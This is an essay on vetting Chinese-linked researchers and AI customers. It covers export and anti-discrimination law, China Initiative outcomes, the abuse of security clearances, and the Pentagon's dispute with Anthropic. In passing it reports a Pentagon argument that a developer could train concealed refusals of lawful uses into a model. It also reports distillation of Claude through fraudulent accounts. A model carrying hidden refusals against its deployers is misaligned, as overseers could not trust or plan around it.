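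A precaution is easier to defend if it doesn't accuse anyone. A laboratory might require an escort for every visitor from certain countries, much as an airline retires every pilot at a certain age. The comparison weakens as the burden grows, because a nationality rule always falls on the same people, while everyone who lives long enough reaches that age. If every laboratory and AI developer in the country applied such a rule, an excluded researcher couldn't continue her work anywhere in that country.

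### What US law allows

US arms-export rules have partly moved away from nationality. Foreign companies that received American defence technology once needed separate permission to share it with many employees from third countries. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011) introduced an exemption for companies that screen those employees for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries.

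One commenter wanted to keep the old standard and cited three men whom the United States had recently prosecuted: Chi Mak, Greg Chung and Noshir Gowadia. The department replied that the rule would not have covered them, because all three were naturalised US citizens, and that all three would have failed the contacts test anyway. The first point is a strong argument against relying on nationality. The second is less convincing, because prosecutors had by then exposed the men's contacts, whereas a company would have had to discover them while the men were hiding them.

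Under the current text of section 126.18, in eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*, if an employee has substantive contacts with people from China or certain other countries, the rule presumes a risk of diversion unless the State Department decides otherwise. The contacts listed include travel, business ties, keeping a home in a restricted country, receiving a salary from one and showing continued allegiance to it. When the State Department adopted the test, it explained that it did not intend to exclude people merely for harmless contact with relatives, though a relative who works for a restricted government would bring closer scrutiny.

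Section 126.18 applies to foreign companies, governments and international organisations, so an American AI developer cannot use it for a Chinese engineer in San Francisco. The developer can copy the section's method, but it generally still needs a licence to give that engineer controlled technology. According to Just Security, exceptions in the ordinary export rules let nationals of partner countries receive some technology without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. If the technology falls under the arms rules, the government's policy is to refuse the licence.

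Federal discrimination law (8 U.S.C. 1324b) bars most employers from rejecting applicants because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. The statute protects only some groups, mostly the same ones that export law does not treat as foreign persons.

| Researcher born in China | Needs a licence to receive controlled technology? | Protected from citizenship-status discrimination in hiring? |
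|---|---|---|
| On a work visa | Generally | No |
| Permanent resident | No | Usually |
| Refugee or asylee | No | Yes |
| Naturalised US citizen | No | Yes |

A permanent resident can lose this protection by not applying for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible.

Visa holders still have some protection under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers with at least 15 staff to discriminate by national origin. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a company could refuse to hire non-citizens, as long as the refusal did not have the purpose or effect of discriminating by national origin. A developer that hired Canadians and Indians on visas but refused all Chinese applicants would therefore take a considerable legal risk.

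Title VII's national-security exception is narrow. It lets an employer reject someone who does not meet a security requirement for the job or the premises, but only if the requirement is part of a government security programme under a statute or executive order. A developer's own fear of Chinese espionage is not such a requirement. Congress could create one by barring Chinese nationals from certain AI jobs. The senators' proposal covers only the national laboratories, so the exception would not protect a private company that copied the proposal.

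Honda Aircraft, which builds business jets in North Carolina, misread export and arms rules as limits on whom it could hire. The Justice Department found that this misreading led the company to publish at least 25 job advertisements that unlawfully required a particular citizenship status. In 2019, Honda Aircraft agreed to pay a civil penalty of $44,626. The rules limited which employees could receive certain technology without a licence. They did not require the company to turn away refugees or permanent residents, who needed no licence.

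The penalty was small for a company of that size, and breaking export law can cost far more. An employer's lawyer may therefore see an unlawful hiring ban as less risky than an export violation. The Justice Department made a similar complaint against SpaceX in 2023, alleging that the company had discouraged refugees and asylees from applying and refused to hire them. The department dropped the case in 2025.

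### Ownership as a test for users

Developers can also apply a group test to customers. Anthropic does not offer its models in China and several other countries, but Chinese companies could get around this by using subsidiaries elsewhere. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025), it extended the ban to organisations whose owners control them from an unsupported region, wherever the organisations operate. This includes any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in such regions.

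Anthropic's reasons resemble the senators'. It argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their employees prefer. This argument is stronger for companies than for people. A parent company in Shenzhen can order its Singapore subsidiary to hand over what it learns from a model, and can replace the managers if they refuse. A Chinese engineer at a bank in London has no such chain of command linking her to the Chinese state, and Anthropic's ownership rule does not stop her from using the bank's account.

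The rule is still a categorical exclusion. It covers a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore that makes appointment software for dentists, although the firm may have nothing to do with the Chinese military. The firm can escape the exclusion only by finding new owners. But losing a supplier is usually less harmful than losing a career, and the firm can buy a model from someone else.

A 50 per cent ownership threshold can be hard to apply. Suppose a company in China owns 60 per cent of a firm in Dubai, which owns 60 per cent of a firm in Dublin. The Chinese company's indirect share of the Dublin firm is only 36 per cent, yet it can control the firm through its majority at each step. The broader wording about control would presumably cover this case. It might also cover a company in which a Chinese investor holds 40 per cent and each other shareholder holds very little, but a customer cannot tell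 from the percentage whether it does.

Anthropic can check a large company's answers about its ownership against public registers, but a company that wants to evade the rule can hide its owners or open accounts in other names. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities for their own models. An ownership check would have been little use against accounts that concealed who was behind them, so Anthropic had to look for suspicious patterns in how the accounts used Claude.

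## What happened when scientists were screened for ties to China?

From November 2018 to February 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets for China's benefit. The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, warned that Beijing was using "non-traditional collectors" such as researchers and graduate students, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021). Over the same years, the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, looked for grant holders who had hidden Chinese positions and funding. Economists and sociologists have since measured what happened to the scientists involved and to many others who were never accused.

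### From spying to paperwork

The Justice Department never defined what counted as a China Initiative case, so journalists at MIT Technology Review built their own database in 2021. It covered 77 cases and 148 defendants, 130 of them of Chinese heritage. Three years into the campaign, prosecutors had convicted less than a third of the defendants, according to a passage quoted in Dechert's *Department of Justice Year-End Update Shows “China Initiative” Prosecutions Are Alive* (2021). Some of the rest were awaiting trial and others were abroad, so not all of them had been cleared.

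The fact that 88 per cent of defendants were of Chinese heritage does not by itself prove bias, since a campaign against Chinese espionage will mostly reach people with ties to China. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, a law review study of economic espionage cases, could not rule out that people of Chinese descent were committing more of these offences than before. The rate at which charges fail is a better sign of error. On this measure, the study found differences between Asian and other defendants that may mean prosecutors charged innocent Asians far more often, though a failed charge doesn't prove innocence.

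In universities, the campaign moved away from prosecuting spying. Law360's *'Overheated'* counted nearly two dozen indicted academics, the vast majority of them charged over errors on government forms or alleged false statements to investigators. More of these cases were dismissed than ended in conviction. Justice Department figures from September 2021 show 12 prosecutions at academic institutions and four convictions. The government provided no evidence of economic espionage in any of the four, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported.

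One likely reason for the shift is that an undeclared post is much easier to prove than an intention to help a foreign government. But a researcher may leave a post off a form either to deceive the funder or because the instructions are unclear. Andrew Lelling, a federal prosecutor who helped create the Initiative, wrote in 2021 that it had been "sound policy" but had "drifted", as quoted in WORLD's *Aiming at China, hitting scientists*. He wanted the department to shut down parts of it.

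How much an unproven charge harmed a scientist depended a good deal on the employer. Lelling himself brought one of the best-known cases, against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whom federal agents arrested on grant fraud charges in January 2021. More than 170 MIT professors signed a letter supporting Chen, and the university paid his legal costs. A year later prosecutors dropped the case because they no longer thought they could prove it. The University of Tennessee, by contrast, fired Anming Hu after his arrest in February 2020 and reinstated him only after a judge had thrown out the charges, according to Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022).

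Visa cases also failed. On 22 July 2021 prosecutors dropped charges against Juan Tang, a cancer researcher they had accused of lying about service in the Chinese military. They dropped four similar cases the next day, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ’s “China Initiative” Falters* (2021).

The Initiative did catch thieves. A hospital researcher in Ohio received 33 months in prison for conspiring to steal trade secrets about using exosomes, tiny particles that cells release, to identify and treat children's diseases. A second hospital researcher received 30 months. AI companies fear the same kind of theft, in which insiders take valuable commercial research.

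### Letters from the National Institutes of Health

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds most public medical research, scrutinized many more scientists. In August 2018 its director, Francis Collins, wrote to universities about undisclosed foreign funding. NIH then asked about 100 institutions to investigate named staff members, most often because it suspected them of holding an undeclared post in China.

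Four years later, 103 of the 246 scientists named in these letters, or 42 per cent, had lost their jobs. NextShark's *NIH acknowledges ‘difficult climate’ for Asian scientists created by China Initiative* reported a later count of 112. Criminal investigations were rare, although, according to The Intercept (2021), an NIH official said in June 2020 that close to a third of the agency's inquiries up to then had involved the FBI. Most of those who lost their jobs therefore never had the evidence against them tested at trial.

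We cannot tell from the job losses how many of the 246 had done something wrong. A university could reasonably dismiss a scientist who had deceived NIH by secretly holding a second full-time post, without accusing them of spying. But universities also depended on NIH for other grants, which gave them a reason to comply even when they doubted an allegation. NIH defended its secrecy as protection for the scientists' privacy, but the secrecy also prevented outsiders from distinguishing serious deception from careless form-filling.

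About 90 per cent of the cases that NIH raised with institutions up to October 2024 concerned China, according to AAJA Voices. *China Initiative Still Haunted*, a data project, reports that the agency received 651 allegations in all but could not provide the citizenship or national origin of the people accused. Without that information, nobody can check whether similar conduct led to an inquiry more often when the scientist was Chinese.

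### What scientists reported

*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 US-based scientists of Chinese descent between December 2021 and March 2022. Stanford SCCEI's summary of the study, *Reverse Brain Drain?*, reports that 72 per cent of respondents did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 per cent had considered leaving the United States. Among those with federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more. Yet 89 per cent of respondents wished to contribute to American leadership in science.

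Among the scientists who intended to avoid grants, 84 per cent said they feared legal liability for a mistake on a form, which was the most common reason. The fear was reasonable, since prosecutors were bringing criminal cases over forms at the time. The finding also suggests that clearer rules could have reduced this fear without any loss of security.

These percentages may not apply to Chinese-descent scientists in general. Xie and colleagues used a convenience sample of people they could reach, rather than a random sample, and frightened scientists may have been more willing to take part. Two of the researchers also chaired the research committee of an advocacy group, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Report on Climate of Fear Among Asian-Origin Scientists and Researchers* (2023). Respondents who felt unsafe blamed anti-Asian hate and violence (65 per cent) almost as often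 as federal investigations (67 per cent).

Xie and colleagues also used the addresses on scientific papers to count scientists with Chinese surnames who had first published in the United States and later moved to an institution abroad. The number rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and departures increased by 75 per cent after the Initiative began. The proportion going to China grew from 48 to 67 per cent.

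The count covers actual moves, not intentions, but it does not show why people moved. Departures were already rising before 2018, and China was offering scientists money, prestige and good laboratories. Narrower definitions give lower counts. Researchers at Princeton found just over 850 academics of Chinese origin who had left tenured or tenure-track posts in the United States for China since 2011, and about 50 more in the first half of 2025, according to a Newsweek article that Emarat Al Youm republished as *واشنطن تخشى خسارة سباق الذكاء الاصطناعي أمام بكين بسبب هجرة الكفاءات*.

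Joint research by scientists in China and the United States also fell. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) describes a drop in jointly written papers that began in 2019, before the pandemic, and interprets the timing as a sign of political influence from both sides. That is plausible, but a trend between two countries can have many causes. One later cause was that China broadened its legal definition of spying in July 2023, as Scientific American noted.

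### Studies with a comparison group

To get closer to cause and effect, economists and political scientists compare scientists whom the tensions should have affected with similar ones whom they should have affected less. They measure how each group changed and subtract one change from the other, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in the affected group) − (change in the comparison group)

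*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) studied the NIH inquiries by comparing two groups of US life scientists. The affected group was 35,140 scientists who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014. The comparison group was 78,086 who had worked with other foreign colleagues but not with anyone in China.

Citations to new papers fell in both groups after 2018, because recent papers have had less time to attract them. On a logarithmic scale, the fall was 0.96 for scientists with ties to China and 0.87 for the others. The difference of 0.09 means roughly 9 per cent fewer citations for scientists with ties to China. After adjusting for earlier productivity and Asian heritage, Jia and colleagues put the loss at about 10 per cent. The number of medical papers fell by only about 2 per cent. Jia and colleagues could not determine whether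 these scientists' papers had become weaker or other scientists had become less willing to cite them.

The method works only if both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Their citations followed similar paths before 2019, and the gap opened a year before the pandemic. The decline was also larger in fields that relied more on NIH money or on work with China. But two of the three years measured afterwards were pandemic years, so losing access to Chinese laboratories could explain part of the decline.

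The effect spread far beyond the scientists who were investigated. By July 2021 the disclosed inquiries had involved 214 scientists. Even if all of them belonged to the affected group, they would make up well under 1 per cent of it. Scientists at universities with publicly reported inquiries did no worse than those elsewhere. Of 12 scientists interviewed, two described losing NIH funding for years, and most were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. Several said they had changed research direction as a result.

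Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, studied ethnicity rather than collaboration, using names to identify people who were probably ethnically Chinese. In the 2025 revision, they estimate that ethnically Chinese students became 15 per cent less likely to enter US doctoral programmes, and that those who did enter became 4 per cent less likely to stay in the US after graduating. They also estimate that ethnically Chinese researchers already in the country became 8 to 11 per cent less productive.

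Many of these changes began around 2016, two years before the China Initiative, so the Initiative cannot have caused all of them. They also affected people with no professional ties to China and people who were probably born in America. Chinese graduate applications and enrolments fell more steeply in Republican-leaning states. Flynn and colleagues conclude that perceived hostility mattered more than any formal rule. If they are right, ending the Initiative alone could not have reversed the damage, and a careful vetting scheme might do less harm than the rhetoric around it.

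Jia and colleagues found no decline before 2019, but they looked at the citations of established life scientists who had worked with China, while Flynn and colleagues also looked at students choosing where to study. Students can react to an election campaign within months, faster than professors with ongoing projects and grants can.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, matched 6,926 scientists who had repeatedly published with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 who had worked only with colleagues from other countries. After 2019, the scientists with ties to China received 17.5 per cent less federal funding a year. Reviewers may have turned down more of their applications, or the scientists may have applied less often, as many in the survey said they wanted to. By the end of 2021, 92 per cent of the scientists with ties to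 China were still publishing, compared with 95 per cent of the others.

Some scientists protected themselves by changing research topics. Chen moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. On average, those who switched lost less funding, but switching gave no measurable protection to scientists of Asian descent or to those early in their careers. In the most sensitive fields, such as electronics and nanotechnology, switching was associated with even larger losses. Scientists of Asian descent made up 56 per cent of the group with ties to China but 64 per cent of those in the group who stopped publishing.

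None of these studies measures how many thefts the investigations prevented. A policy that reduced some scientists' citations by a tenth might still be worthwhile if it had stopped a few major thefts, but nobody has produced a comparable estimate of that benefit.

### Leading AI researchers

Most leading AI researchers of Chinese origin in the United States have stayed there. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) traced 100 of them who worked at American universities or companies in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

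The study has no comparison group, so we cannot tell whether 13 departures in six years is unusual. It also includes only people who had already built careers in the United States, so it leaves out anyone who decided not to come. Flynn and colleagues found the largest change in that group. The 87 per cent figure could therefore hold steady even if fewer newcomers were arriving.

Reports about Chinese AI talent cite many other percentages, which seem to conflict mainly because they describe different groups.

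| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| A quarter | Authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2018 who had studied in China as undergraduates |
| 29%, or "nearly one-third" | Top AI researchers worldwide in 2019 with a first degree from China |
| 47% | The same group's share in 2022 |
| 38% | Top AI researchers working in the United States in 2022 who came from China |
| 59%, falling to 42% | Top AI researchers of all origins who worked in the United States in 2019 and 2022 |
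| Nine in ten | Chinese nationals with US doctorates in AI who stayed at least five years, in data up to 2018 |

MIT Technology Review (2024) shows that the fall from 59 to 42 per cent is in the share of elite researchers from all countries who work in the United States. The Newsweek article wrongly presents it as a fall in the share of Chinese-origin researchers who work there. Much of the change comes from China training and employing more researchers at home, so it is weak evidence that scientists are fleeing the United States.

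The Hoover Institution found that 70.3 per cent of the internationally mobile researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had ended up in China, while Carnegie found that many of the researchers it studied had stayed in the United States. The results seem to conflict because Hoover started with contributors to a Chinese company's research, who were more likely to have returned to China, while Carnegie started with people at American institutions.

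Yao Shunyu, a physicist by training, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025. In a blog post, he attributed about 40 per cent of his decision to what he called Anthropic's anti-China statements, including its description of China as an adversarial nation. He believed most of his colleagues would disagree with such statements. He said he could not discuss the internal matters behind the larger part of his decision. He did not say that anyone had vetted him or restricted his work. Carnegie would count him as having stayed, since he moved from one US company to another. A different Yao Shunyu left OpenAI the same year and became chief scientist at Tencent in China.

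### The case that the threat was real

Defenders of tighter checks have more evidence than the failed prosecutions suggest. *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022), from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists 152 incidents up to 2020. About three-quarters date from 2010 onwards, although CSIS warns that the increase may partly reflect better reporting. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), from the technology policy institute ITIF, describes hacking, insider theft and technology transfer disguised as collaboration as parts of one system. In April 2021 the FBI had about 2,000 open economic espionage cases linked to the Chinese government. An open case is only a suspicion, but cases can stay secret for years, so the small number of prosecutions does not show that there was little to find.

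In October 2026 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party released more than 700 pages of records from about 30 investigations by the inspector general of the National Science Foundation, another large research funder. The records describe undisclosed Chinese appointments and salaries, membership of talent recruitment programmes, and failures to disclose that spanned several years, grants and universities. The committee argued that some of this could not be explained as paperwork errors, according to The Tribune's *US House Committee urges passage of SIRA Act*.

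The committee is persuasive on that point. A scientist who repeatedly conceals a foreign salary on applications has probably not misunderstood the form, and the funder has a legitimate interest in knowing who else is paying the scientist. But the committee was campaigning for a bill when it released the files. Thirty investigations of people already under suspicion cannot show how common such concealment is, and undisclosed salaries do not by themselves establish that anyone passed on secrets. Financial Express' *What is the SIRA Act* similarly argues that individual allegations do not establish wrongdoing by every researcher with a foreign affiliation.

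The bill would restrict federally funded work with organisations on US government lists, whatever the researcher's nationality. According to the House Select Committee on China, the National Science Foundation has announced a similar policy that bars leading staff on its grants from holding posts at listed organisations. Such a rule is easier to follow than a general duty to avoid suspicion, because a researcher can look up an organisation before accepting a post there.

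Some advocates of research security also criticize the prosecutions. Jeffrey Stoff, the former intelligence analyst, told the Senate that the focus on criminal cases overlooked most of the threat, because China can often obtain university research without breaking espionage or trade-secret law. Stoff (2025) called the government's message that China steals secrets from universities "misleading and misguided". On his view, the Initiative could be unfair to scientists and still do little to prevent the losses it targeted.

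### A "China Initiative 2.0"

Congress considered reviving the Initiative in a spending bill for fiscal 2026 but removed the provision after 82 civil rights organisations objected. Some lawyers think the government has resumed it without using the name. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who defended Chen, told a panel in June 2026 that "we are clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". He said that federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China had increased greatly, and that most had not led to charges (Seth 2026, *‘China Initiative 2.0’*).

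Fisher hears from people who need a defence lawyer, so he would notice an increase early but cannot measure its size. Another lawyer on the panel, Clay Zhu, said the authorities had moved from criminal prosecution to civil enforcement, which attracts less attention. If so, a database like MIT Technology Review's would miss much of the activity.

Some recent prosecutions have succeeded. Youhuang Xiang, a researcher at Indiana University, pleaded guilty in April to a smuggling charge involving material from *E. coli* bacteria, though his plea does not establish espionage. He spent four months in detention before the United States deported him (Samson, 2026, *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*).

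### What the record can show about AI companies

Most of this evidence concerns academics, who publish their work, depend on public grants and can often change topic. An engineer at an AI company may publish nothing, so a count of papers or citations would miss any effect on their work. Engineers may also tolerate more scrutiny than professors would, because they are highly paid. Flynn and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sim and Hong, which found that US–China tensions led highly skilled Chinese immigrants in American companies to work harder. That is the opposite of the decline in universities, though people who work harder because they fear for their jobs may still leave when they get the chance.

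Screening AI developers' staff can probably also affect many more people than it investigates. In the earlier example of a developer with 2,000 employees of one nationality, a gap of three percentage points, like the one Li and colleagues found in scientists' survival rates, would mean about 60 extra departures. The real number could be much smaller, because a private background check is less frightening than a public arrest, or larger, because rival companies are eager to hire AI engineers.

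The NIH inquiries are a closer model for an AI company than the prosecutions are, because the employer made the final decision, usually in private. The inquiries show why an employer should not let an outside agency's suspicion decide the outcome, especially when it depends on that agency for money. An AI developer that wants a large Pentagon contract could face the same pressure as a university that needed NIH grants.

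AI companies could use their own personnel files to produce better evidence than any of these studies. A developer that introduced new checks could compare how resignations and rejected job offers changed among the people most affected with how they changed among everyone else.

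## Can vetting be turned against critics and rivals?

Fear and carelessness can explain much of what happened to scientists under the China Initiative. But the people who run a vetting system can also use it to exclude someone deliberately, for a purpose not stated in its rules.

Suppose an engineer has criticised her employer in a newspaper, and a security official wants her removed. The rules let him withdraw access from anyone whose judgement is in doubt. He does not have to tell her why, and no outsider can check his decision. He writes "concerns about judgement" in her file. An honest official who had learned that she was meeting a foreign agent might write the same words, and in both cases her colleagues would see that she had lost access.

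Broad vetting criteria let officials deal with unforeseen dangers, secrecy protects sources, and light review leaves decisions to people who know the subject. Together, these features also protect an official who acts from spite. The official may not have to lie, since it is easy to believe that someone who attacks an institution cannot be trusted with its secrets.

### The loyalty programme of 1947

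In March 1947 President Truman ordered loyalty checks on all federal civilian employees and applicants. Officials could dismiss anyone they had reasonable grounds to think disloyal. They could count as evidence of disloyalty a person's "sympathetic association" with any group on the attorney general's list of subversive organisations, and he listed groups without hearing their side. In 1951 Truman lowered the standard for dismissal to a reasonable doubt about a person's loyalty.

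By a commonly cited count, officials had checked more than 4.7 million people by 1953. They dismissed or rejected about 560, roughly one in 8,400, and more than 6,000 others resigned or withdrew while their cases were open. Other counts differ, partly because they cover different periods. Seth Richardson, who chaired the board that heard appeals, told senators in 1950 that the programme had found no espionage.

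Soviet intelligence did have sources in the US government in the 1940s. But decoded Soviet cables, not a loyalty check, led the FBI to Judith Coplon, a Justice Department analyst whom it arrested in 1949. The loyalty programme may have deterred other spies, but nobody can measure that effect.

Dorothy Bailey, who trained staff at the US Employment Service, lost her job because informants said she had been a Communist. She denied it, and neither she nor the board knew who the informants were. At her hearing, the board asked whether she had written to the Red Cross about its practice of separating blood by the donor's race. Her answer could not be evidence of espionage. The board may have been punishing her for opposing segregation, or its members may have sincerely thought that Communists were more likely to oppose it. The Supreme Court split evenly in 1951, which left her dismissal in place.

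### Oppenheimer and Qian

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In 1949, as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, he opposed a rapid programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Lewis Strauss, who had supported the programme, became head of the Commission in 1953. That December, the Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance.

The 1954 hearing was badly unfair. The FBI listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passed reports to Strauss, and the Commission's lawyer used secret documents that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see. A board voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The commissioners agreed, four to one, a day before his clearance would have expired anyway. They said his views on the bomb were not a reason, and cited his character and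 associations.

Strauss had a reasonable case against Oppenheimer, who admitted that he had lied to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. Several of Oppenheimer's friends and relatives had also been Communists. An official today could refuse a clearance on those facts, but the Commission had known most of them when it cleared him in 1947. Since then, President Eisenhower had made the standard stricter, which could legitimately explain a different result, but Oppenheimer had also made powerful enemies.

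In December 2022, 55 years after J. Robert Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision to revoke his security clearance because the Commission had broken its own rules. Her order did not address whether he should have had a clearance.

Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, lost his clearance in 1950 after the FBI alleged that he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. He denied it. When he tried to leave for China, officials seized his luggage and detained him for about two weeks. The government then ordered him deported as a Communist but forbade him to leave because of what he knew. It let him go in 1955, during talks with China about American prisoners, and he later led China's missile programme.

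Nobody proved that Qian had spied, and there is little sign that the officials had a hidden purpose. His case is therefore better evidence of the harm a weak suspicion can do than of deliberate misuse. He had applied for US citizenship the year before he lost his clearance, and might well have stayed if he had kept it.

### The clearances withdrawn in 2025

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked the clearances of about 50 former officials. Most had signed a 2020 letter suggesting that Russia was behind the release of emails from a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son. In March he ordered the same for 15 more people, including Biden, Kamala Harris, two New York prosecutors who had brought cases against him, and Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. Separate orders suspended clearances at law firms that had worked for his opponents or employed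 lawyers who had investigated him.

The administration argued that a clearance is a privilege, and that the letter's signatories had used their standing as intelligence officials to influence an election. Former officials keep access mainly so that the government can consult them, so a president who will never consult them has little reason to maintain it. Biden had likewise stopped Trump's intelligence briefings in 2021. The lack of consultation justifies ending access that the government does not need, but it does not explain why most people on the March list were Trump's opponents and critics. It also does not apply to lawyers like Zaid, who needed access for their current clients.

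Four law firms sued, and in May and June 2025 four judges, two of them appointed by a Republican president, struck down the orders. Trump withdrew his order against a fifth firm, Paul Weiss, within a week, after it promised $40 million of free legal work for causes he supported. Promising free work does not make a firm's lawyers safer with secrets, so the deal is strong evidence that protecting secrets was not the main concern.

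These rulings are consistent with courts' usual deference only because the judges could treat a blanket suspension as something other than a prediction about an individual, as Judge Ali later did in Zaid's case. The government has appealed.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label more typically given to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). The Chinese developer DeepSeek is a more ordinary target, and *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* (Howard and Lerman, 2026) describes recent restrictions on DeepSeek as a sign that such powers are growing in importance.

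The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

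On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to concede. If it refused, he would designate it a risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude as essential to national security. Dario Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm.

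The Pentagon's best argument is that commanders cannot plan around a tool if its maker may object to a lawful operation. Anthropic trains Claude, so it could build a refusal into the next version, and testers might miss it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call for permission whenever it needed an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier which reserves control over lawful military uses creates real uncertainty.

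Anthropic replied that its limits were open terms in a contract. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. It had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In its view, the government was punishing it for speaking out.

Hegseth had used two statutes, so two courts heard the case. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon, two to one, on 25 September. Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, as he had in the case of the FBI employee Jason Lee.

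| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | The risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | The risk that someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Must the supplier be hostile? | Yes | No |
| Was speech the reason? | Yes, the government wanted a public example | No, the contract talks had failed |
| Was advance notice necessary? | Yes, nothing was urgent | No, war with Iran was days away |
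| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The majority of the federal appeals court in Washington said the legal definition of a supply chain risk depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

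The majority's reading gives the decision-maker wide discretion. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a cloud provider would become a risk by saying it will cut off a customer that does not pay. If the statutory test is only what a supplier could do, evidence of the government's motive matters only to the constitutional claims, which the judges rejected.

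The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work, but Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic is void. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises contractors to treat the surviving designation as binding. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed this on 18 November. The court had apparently not decided by early December. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

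### Signs of misuse

The timing fits retaliation and a failed negotiation equally well, because the punishment came a day after Amodei's statement and on the day of Hegseth's deadline. The order of later events is stronger evidence of retaliation, since Hegseth announced the result on a Friday and Michael's four-page memorandum justifying it is dated the following Monday. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court filing in which seventeen former national security officials called this sequence "the hallmark of pretext".

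In an emergency, an honest official may have to act before writing down the reasons. The approach of war might have been such an emergency, but the Pentagon gave itself up to six months to stop using Claude. Anthropic pointed out this contradiction in the Washington case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company also had to sue before it had seen the reasons. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that a determination dated 3 March reached it only on 19 March.

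The Pentagon also departed from its normal procedure. Notice & Comment observed that it could have ended the relationship through ordinary purchasing rules, but it chose a rarely used security law. Its regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to write the risk assessment for the designation that Lin reviewed. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with the company. He said his office had taken over such work for AI after a reorganisation. Even if that is true, he still had a conflict of interest. Hegseth certified that no milder measure would do, but Lin found nothing in the record to show that anyone had considered one.

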